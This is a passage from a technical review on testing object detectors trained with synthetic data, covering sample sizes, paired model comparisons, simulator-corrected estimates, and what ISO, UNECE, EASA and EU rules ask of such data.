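How to divide the data into training and test sets depends on where the system will work. A robotaxi company that wants better detection at one junction can test at that junction on different days. A carmaker that sells in many cities should hold out whole cities. Abbaspour and colleagues advise separating training and test data by place, by time and by the similarity of their image features. The developer must divide the data before fitting any reconstruction or generator, and should log which recordings and models contributed to each synthetic image. That is difficult with a pretrained generator whose makers do not disclose its training videos, which may include public driving datasets. Testing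 on drives recorded after the generator was finished avoids the problem.

A test set also gives weaker evidence once it has been used to make choices, as in *DriveDreamer-RSI* and in Mohamed and Huang's comparison of learning rates. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used scenes set aside from the training data to settle the design of their collision-warning software, and only then looked at the validation results.

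### How many cases a test needs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a test without misses:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that a detector's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. With one miss in n cases, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n, so showing the same limit takes about 4,700 or 6,300 cases. If the 101 images in Foggy Driving were independent cases and a detector missed nothing, the result would show only that its miss rate is below about 3%.

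A good model can fail such a test. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a miss. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 19,400 cases and can allow up to 12 misses. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses this approach for a limit of 1 in 1,000, calculating the smallest sample that gives a system at least an 80% chance of passing, depending on how far the system's true miss rate is below that limit.

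These formulas apply only to independent cases. Frames of one video are not independent, because the cause of a miss usually persists from one frame to the next. Suppose 3,000 frames show 30 pedestrians, each in 100 frames. The test then has at most 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 10%, not 0.1%. A better unit is the encounter, which counts as a miss if the detector has not found the person by the time the car must brake.

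A common approximation for groups of m related frames is

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between the results of two frames in the same group. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames from 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 290 independent frames.

The developer can avoid estimating r by resampling whole scenes. Xiong and colleagues drew 150 scenes at random from their set of 150, with repeats allowed, kept all the frames of each drawn scene and calculated the score. They did this 2,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the scores. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, likewise base their main tests on whole recordings. They note that their early-warning analysis uses 86 unsafe events, far fewer than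 the number of frames.

Much lower failure rates are impractical to measure directly, so engineers combine tests of separate sensors. In an illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited sample, they estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

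The saving depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If two sensors each miss 1 pedestrian in 500, both miss the same one 4 times in a million when their errors are unrelated, but about 200 times in a million when the errors have a correlation of only 0.1. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) finds that the saving approaches the independent case only if the correlation is about as small as the failure rate. It calculates that two weakly correlated subsystems would need 36.9 billion test frames in the best case. Augmentation could raise the correlation, for instance if camera and lidar models both train on scenes from one simulator that has no people in wheelchairs.

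### Comparing two models on the same cases

Comparing the old and new models takes fewer cases if both process the same recordings. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians at night and the new one misses 80. If these figures came from two separate groups of 1,000 pedestrians, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the new model might be no better.

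If both models are tested on the same 1,000 people, the developer can count the disagreements, meaning the people whom only one model misses. Suppose both models miss the same 70 people, only the old model misses another 30, and only the new one misses another 10. The improvement is still 2 points, but the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 3.2 because the 70 shared misses cancel out. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The developer should also look at the 10 people whom only the new model misses. If most of them are close to the car, the improvement may not be worth having.

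Xiong and colleagues' results show the benefit of comparing versions on the same scenes. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm a minute, two versions of their software detected 68.7% and 50.4% of the collision episodes in one driving network's plans. The separate intervals overlap (58.7% to 78.0% and 40.0% to 61.2%), but when both versions were scored on the same resampled scenes, the difference was 18.3 percentage points with an interval of 8.8 to 27.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

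These calculations account for the uncertainty from the choice of test scenes but not for the randomness of training. A developer who trains five baselines and five augmented models should report how much the scores vary between training seeds as well as the interval across scenes. If all ten models are scored on the same 1,000 pedestrians, the sample size is still 1,000 pedestrians, even though there are 10,000 results.

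### Testing many slices

A developer might divide the test set into slices by light, weather, distance and type of road user. If augmentation changed nothing and the developer tested 20 independent slices, each with a 5% risk of falsely showing an effect, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Farooq et al. use Holm's correction to keep the risk of any false positive across all slices at or below 5%. The p-value of a slice is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good on that slice. With 20 slices, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the slices before that point count as changed.

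This suits claims of improvement, but it makes real losses harder to detect. Suppose a slice contains 50 children. The old model missed one of them, and the new model misses the same child and three others. The miss rate has risen from 2% to 8%, but if the models were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same model a quarter of the time. The usual tests would not find the loss significant, even without the correction.

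In step 7, the developer therefore sets a margin, such as one percentage point, and accepts the new model only if the 95% upper limit on the loss lies below that margin in every protected slice. The developer doesn't need to correct for the number of slices, because a model whose true loss exceeds the margin in one slice must still pass on that slice to be accepted, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

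Harmless models often fail when they must pass on every slice. If a model has a 90% chance of passing on each of 20 independent slices, it passes on all of them only 12% of the time. Even a 90% chance requires about 1,700 cases per slice, assuming a margin of one percentage point and two equally good models that disagree on 2% of cases. The developer therefore has to choose a few slices before seeing any results, based on their importance to the hazard, and record enough cases for each.

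### Adding synthetic tests to real ones

Simulated cases are easy to produce in large numbers, so they can outweigh the real ones when both are pooled into a single miss rate. With 1,000 real cases and 100,000 synthetic ones, the result would be almost entirely the model's miss rate on synthetic cases, with a narrow confidence interval around what may be the wrong value. Kulynych and colleagues warn that standard methods give invalid confidence intervals when they treat synthetic cases as real. They recommend procedures such as *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of real measurements to correct a large set of predictions.

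For a perception test, the developer makes a synthetic twin of each real case and runs the model on both. The estimate is

miss rate = mean of all synthetic results + mean of (real − synthetic) over the pairs

where a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0. Suppose the model misses 10.0% of pedestrians in 100,000 synthetic cases. On 1,000 matched pairs, it misses 11.0% of the real pedestrians and 10.4% of their twins. The estimate is 10.0% + 0.6%, or 10.6%. The paired cases happened to be slightly harder than average, which the synthetic results reveal, so the estimate is lower than the 11.0% from real data alone.

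How much this helps depends on whether the model misses the same people in the real and synthetic versions. The table below assumes that the model misses 10% of real and 10% of synthetic pedestrians, and that there are enough synthetic cases to make their average almost exact. The last two columns compare the variance of the estimate with the variance from the real cases alone.

| Correlation | Missed in both, per 1,000 pairs | Missed in only one | Variance, full weight | Variance, best weight |
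|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82 | 36 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 108 | 120% | 84% |

The full-weight figures can be calculated from how often the paired results disagree. A real result alone has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The difference within a pair is +1 or −1 when the results disagree and 0 otherwise. At a correlation of 0.8, 36 of the 1,000 pairs disagree, so the difference has a variance of 0.036, which is 40% of 0.09. The 1,000 pairs therefore give an estimate as precise as 2,500 real cases would. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance is 0.108, or 120% of 0.09, so the synthetic tests make the estimate less precise. They improve it only when the correlation is above 0.5.

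Down-weighting the synthetic results removes this risk. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every synthetic result in the formula by a weight. With n pairs, k further synthetic cases and a correlation of ρ, the best weight reduces the variance to

1 − [k / (k + n)] × ρ²

of its value with real data alone. When k is very large this is 1 − ρ², which gives the 36% and 84% in the table. A correlation of zero brings no gain, but no harm either. In practice the developer has to estimate the weight, and a small sample can give a poor estimate.

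Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives that a neural simulator had reconstructed. Using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives from junctions, plus 781 more simulated cases, reduced the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 cases for the same precision. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, but the simulator was replaying recorded drives under the same driving software, and a distance between vehicles is easier to reproduce than a missed detection. For a walking robot the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator did not reduce the number of real tests needed until the researchers trained a small model to predict real results from simulated ones.

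Gains have been more modest for a robot arm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used 60 pairs at a time. Simulation saved over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20% at 0.59 and none at −0.05. The researchers also tested a method like Luo and colleagues'. As they added simulated cases, its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, because the method estimates its own uncertainty from a few pairs. The researchers' own intervals are valid for any sample size. At higher confidence levels, these were still narrower than intervals from real trials alone, while the other method's were not.

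The pairs must also be a random sample of the target distribution. If the developer reconstructs only clear, simple scenes, the correction will be too small for other scenes. The method helps little when misses are very rare. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand pairs contain about one real miss, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to averages and say that testing rare, severe failures is a separate task.

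Simulation can suggest which real conditions to test. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, describe synthetic data as a "probe" that changes one condition at a time. Hagn, for example, varied the time of day in rendered scenes to find lighting in which a model fails. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines simulated results with a few real ones to estimate the scenarios in which a model is most likely to fail in reality, and tests those next. Real cases chosen this way are no longer a random sample, so their plain average overstates the miss rate.

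### Training and testing with the same simulator

If a developer trains a detector on one simulator's fog and tests it in the same simulator, the test mainly measures how well the detector has learned that fog. Any mistake in the fog formula affects the training and test data equally, so the test doesn't reveal it. This is how Mohamed and Huang's detectors could improve in simulated fog but not in real fog.

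Hagn argues that the difference between rendered and real images no longer significantly affects validation if the sensor model is realistic enough. This is more plausible for a detector trained on real images than for one trained on the same renderings. For example, a detector might miss 30% of pedestrians in both real and simulated fog, then, after training on simulated fog, miss 10% in the simulator but 28% in reality. The simulator matched the real miss rate before retraining and now underestimates it by 18 percentage points, although the simulator has not changed. A developer therefore has to rerun the matched pairs for every retrained model instead of reusing an old correction.

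Testing a model in a second simulator from another maker exposes its reliance on cues that exist only in the first, but not errors common to both, such as those caused by using the same formula for fog. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) tests driving without rendered images. The researchers train a *perception error model* to imitate the mistakes of a perception system trained on real images. The simulator supplies the positions of objects, the error model determines which of them the car detects, and the planner reacts. This tests the planner against realistic mistakes, but the error model needs real recordings of the condition being tested, so a developer without recordings of real fog can't model perception errors in fog this way.

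Closed-loop tests with camera images usually need a simulator, so the problem returns in step 8. Xiong and colleagues used NeuroNCAP, which renders dangerous scenes with NeuRAD. When the car braked on their software's warning, the collision rate of the driving network UniAD fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. They trained and tested the software on different scenes, so it could not memorise the test streets, but all the images came from the same renderer. The scenarios were also built around impending collisions, so the collision rate is weak evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

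### Which steps published studies leave out

No published study of augmentation appears to follow the whole procedure. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) covers several steps on a small scale. It compares detectors trained on up to 160 real images, up to 500 synthetic images and mixtures of both. It repeats the training runs, tests on real images and reports 95% intervals. But every run with a given mixture used the same training images, so the intervals do not include the variation that would come from using a different set of images.

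Xiong and colleagues resampled whole scenes, compared methods on the same scenes and added a closed-loop test, but they studied warning software rather than augmentation and did not train each version with several seeds. Much of the driving research on synthetic data also lacks repeated training, including the object-insertion study by Zeng and colleagues and the roadside-camera study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Liao and colleagues repeated their training but measured collisions only on recorded drives.

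Breakdowns by class or distance are more common, but studies usually report them as results, not as conditions that a model has to meet. If the Korean digital-twin study had set a one-point margin for close vehicles in advance, DETR3D would have failed because it lost 2.2 points within 15 metres, despite its higher average.

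## What do standards and regulators ask of synthetic data?

A carmaker that has tested its retrained detector still has to justify the result to safety assessors and approval authorities. The main standards and rules for cars neither ban nor require synthetic training data. They do require the developer to show that the data suit the conditions of use and, if test evidence comes from a simulator, that the simulator is credible. The developer sets most of the numerical criteria.

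### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

Car safety engineers traditionally dealt with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, which the standard ISO 26262 still covers. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. For example, a car whose camera faces a low sun may fail to detect the vehicle ahead, even though the camera has no fault. Engineers call the low sun a *triggering condition* because it exposes a limit of the system.

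Engineers also classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Verification deals with known hazards, and validation looks for unknown ones (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). A simulator suits verification well because it can repeat a known hazard with many variations. In validation, it can reveal dangerous combinations of modelled conditions, but it will not produce ice on the lens unless someone has modelled ice.

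Training data can affect safety even in a component that a fault analysis rates as low-risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, possibly because the network learned poorly, the function may switch on when the driver needs to steer. Because the driver remains responsible, this error fell into the lowest class under ISO 26262, which requires only ordinary quality management. Under ISO 21448, the same error could cause severe injury and called for a further risk assessment.

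### ISO/PAS 8800: the dataset lifecycle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. Under it, developers treat a dataset much as engineers treat a safety-related part. They write requirements for the dataset, design and build it, verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use, and maintain it after release. Abbaspour and colleagues write in their paper on dataset safety that recorded, synthetic and augmented data are all options at the design stage.

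They list nine safety properties from the document: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Several correspond to problems with synthetic data described earlier.

| Property | How synthetic data could violate it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The rendered night scenes contain no children |
| Correctness | The generator leaves out a pedestrian whose label remains |
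| Independence | Reconstructions of the test streets enter the training set |
| Representativeness | Simulated fog covers streets with clear-day traffic |
| Traceability | Nobody recorded which drives the generator learned from |

Verifying a dataset against its requirements can be almost mechanical. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. But 10,000 annotated renderings of one junction would pass, so the developer needs validation to find out whether the images are useful.

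In their validation example, a network mistakes shadows for obstacles, so the developer generates scenes with hazardous shadows and adds them to the test set. Abbaspour and colleagues regard the result as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, but it is evidence only about simulated shadows. Unless the developer also tests with real shadows, the validation has the circular dependency that Kulynych and colleagues described.

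*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a research proposal for building safety arguments, recommends that developers show that the model performs about equally well on real and synthetic data and processes them similarly. They can check for similar processing by comparing the activations of the model's neurons. This resembles the tests of the real-to-simulation gap and has the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide how similar is enough.

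Developers who add synthetic images to the training data also have to revisit their existing safety evidence. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. A developer who later fine-tunes a detector on synthetic snow scenes therefore has to show again that it works in sunshine.

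### Does ISO/PAS 8800 make synthetic data compulsory?

Published papers disagree about what the document requires. Hodge and colleagues write that it mandates synthetic edge-case scenarios, to find gaps in the data and the model and to test how well the model generalises. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues write only that the document recommends following its guidelines when a safety-critical component contains an AI model.

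The weaker reading fits ISO's text better. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and ISO acknowledges in the introduction to this standard that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk are not possible, because AI applications vary so much and change so quickly. The standard focuses instead on principles for a safety argument that each project writes for itself. In the August 2024 draft, ISO put "Augmentation of data" in an annex marked "informative", meaning it contains advice but no requirements.

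Anyone who claims to follow ISO/PAS 8800 must meet its requirements on data, which Hawkins (2025) lists in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must define a dataset lifecycle, analyse the dataset for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and keep a traceable link between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements. None of the listed requirements mentions synthetic data. A developer who finds too little heavy rain in the dataset must address the gap, but may do so by recording more drives in heavy rain. If the detector still fails in heavy rain, the developer must report this limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who could then disable the function in such weather.

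### Tracing a safety requirement to a data gap

Hawkins works through an example in which a car has to detect stop signs:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. From this the engineers derive a requirement for the detector, which must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Other requirements limit false detections and position errors.
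3. They translate these into an mAP of at least 0.90, to be maintained across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
4. The data requirement is that the dataset must contain every viable combination of these conditions.
5. A count shows too few images with heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones and checks a random sample of them for relevance and accuracy.

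The fourth step is demanding. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. Covering every combination for each of the example dataset's 43 traffic sign classes would take more than 74,000 images, even with only one of each, and the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible and Hawkins merges some of the rare classes, but a developer could hardly record the rest on the road.

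The example also uses altered images in verification, though people outside the development team create that dataset. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a setting of 0.5 on an artificial haze scale, but someone still has to establish how much real fog that setting represents. The training set also contains fog from simple mathematical models, so the developer should check for the failure Mohamed and Huang found, in which detectors improved in simulated fog but not in real fog.

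Hawkins finds the gap by counting images. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, a 2025 proposal from the engineering company Bosch and the University of Kassel, start from the model's performance. They describe the operational design domain as a set of variables, such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian. A point o in the domain is one combination of values. The model is acceptable there if

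P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is its performance, τ the required level and α the accepted risk of being wrong.

Suppose a detector must have a recall of at least 95% for pedestrians on wet roads at dusk, with α at 5%. If it finds all 20 pedestrians in the test set, and every recall was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that its true recall is at least 95% is only about 66%. The condition fails because there are too few test cases, which Moustafa and colleagues call a data gap. The detector would have to find 58 pedestrians without a miss to meet the condition. If it misses 20 of 100 pedestrians, the probability is practically zero, and the developer has a confirmed performance gap.

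If a confirmed gap comes from the training data, the developer generates scenes for that combination of conditions, adds them to the real training data, retrains and tests again. More data will not close the gap if sensor noise hides the pedestrians or the network's design is unsuitable. Testing all combinations would take too long, so Moustafa and colleagues suggest covering every pair of conditions first and adding larger combinations only where safety depends on them.

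The concept includes a record of why each synthetic image was made, which a developer can show to an assessor. But Moustafa and colleagues report no experiments, and they propose to generate the training samples with the same pipeline that produces the test samples. The final test in the loop therefore needs real images, even if synthetic ones are good enough for finding suspicious conditions at the start.

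### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules exist as two parallel texts because countries take part under two treaties. Authorities approve vehicle types under the first text, UN Regulation 185, and countries carry the second, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. The Chinese representative told the drafting group that China's national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

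The manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also needs an audited safety management system, meaning documented processes and responsibilities for the product's whole life. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are on sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

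Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. In practice, a manufacturer that uses simulated near-collisions as evidence must show that the simulator predicts what the real car would do. UNECE's working group has been drafting guidance on this and other parts of the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2026 version covers frameworks for judging simulations and adds no new obligations.

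These criteria cover simulation used as test evidence, and the published summaries list no separate requirement for synthetic training data. This makes some sense, because real tests can expose a detector trained on unrealistic synthetic fog, whereas an inaccurate test simulator can hide the flaw. Training data may still be examined indirectly, when auditors review the development process or when the manufacturer relies on that data in its safety case.

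The two uses are harder to separate when one simulator serves both. In that case, the manufacturer should compare simulated and real results again after each retraining, even if no auditor asks for it.

### Aviation: complete and representative data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Engineers can trace the requirements of conventional aviation software line by line into the code, but they cannot trace them into the weights of a neural network. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore bases much of the assurance on the data and the training process. Applicants have to show, among other things, that their datasets are complete and representative. A dataset is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its important characteristics are distributed as they are in operation.

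Representativeness and completeness can conflict. A random sample of landings is representative, but it may contain no approach to a short runway at dusk in haze. Including every combination of conditions in equal numbers makes a set complete but overrepresents the rare ones. Simulated runway images like those in LARD can help with completeness, but data on how often each condition occurs has to come from flight records or weather data. An applicant could train on a balanced set and use a separate set with realistic frequencies to estimate the error rate in service.

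In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would turn this approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways to comply with them. The consultation ran until February 2026. Such a notice does not bind applicants until EASA adopts a final text.

### The EU AI Act and medical devices

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and decide how to address them. The article mentions synthetic data only in connection with privacy. A provider may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice.

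These duties do not apply directly to most car and aircraft systems, which remain under their own sector laws. The Act instead requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The version adopted in 2024 applied directly to medical devices and set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028, so manufacturers should work from the current amended text rather than the 2024 timetable.

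A newer specification for medical AI covers data management within a manufacturer's quality system. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, it addresses annotation, traceability, representativeness and how long data remain valid, and leaves requirements for particular devices to other documents.

DNV, an assurance company rather than a regulator, explicitly addresses synthetic data in *Six steps to achieving trustworthy synthetic data in healthcare*. The steps are to define the intended use, assess the data used to train the generator, evaluate the generation, compare the output with real benchmarks, carry out analytical and clinical validation, and document the results on a "synthetic data card". For a generator of chest X-rays, the second step could reveal that all the training images came from one hospital, which a realism score computed on that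 hospital's images would not show.

### The thresholds left to the developer

ISO 21448 offers several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Those listed by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues include being at least as safe as the existing system and reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Developers must turn the chosen principle into a numerical risk target for the vehicle and then into targets for each class of scenario. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this work is finished before the AI team starts. Werling and colleagues object that it is not finished for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver takes over on request.

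The UN rules set no overall figure either. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that the draft relied on a safety case and did not prescribe a single performance metric. People can agree on "a competent human driver" as a standard, but to apply it to stop signs in fog, a developer must first measure how often competent drivers miss them. UNECE's members are also discussing virtual tests for other vehicle regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

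A detector can meet a precise limit on failed frames and still miss too many stop signs. Suppose a car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one. Hawkins's requirement allows the detector to fail in 5% of frames. If these failures are spread evenly across the signs, the car still detects every sign, but if they are concentrated on dirty or half-hidden signs, it could miss 25 signs completely and still meet the requirement. The developer would need a second limit, on the number of signs missed in every frame before the car has to brake.

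The numerical requirements for datasets have even less justification. Abbaspour and colleagues require 2,200 real test frames in one example, 10,000 images in another and a maximum occlusion of 70% for pedestrians in a third. They say that reviewers should check whether 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but give no calculation for that figure. Developers also have to choose the largest acceptable difference between real and synthetic results, the share of synthetic images in training, and how much performance they will accept losing in conditions that the old model handled well. An assessor can reasonably ask developers for the calculation behind each choice and whether they made that choice before seeing the test results.
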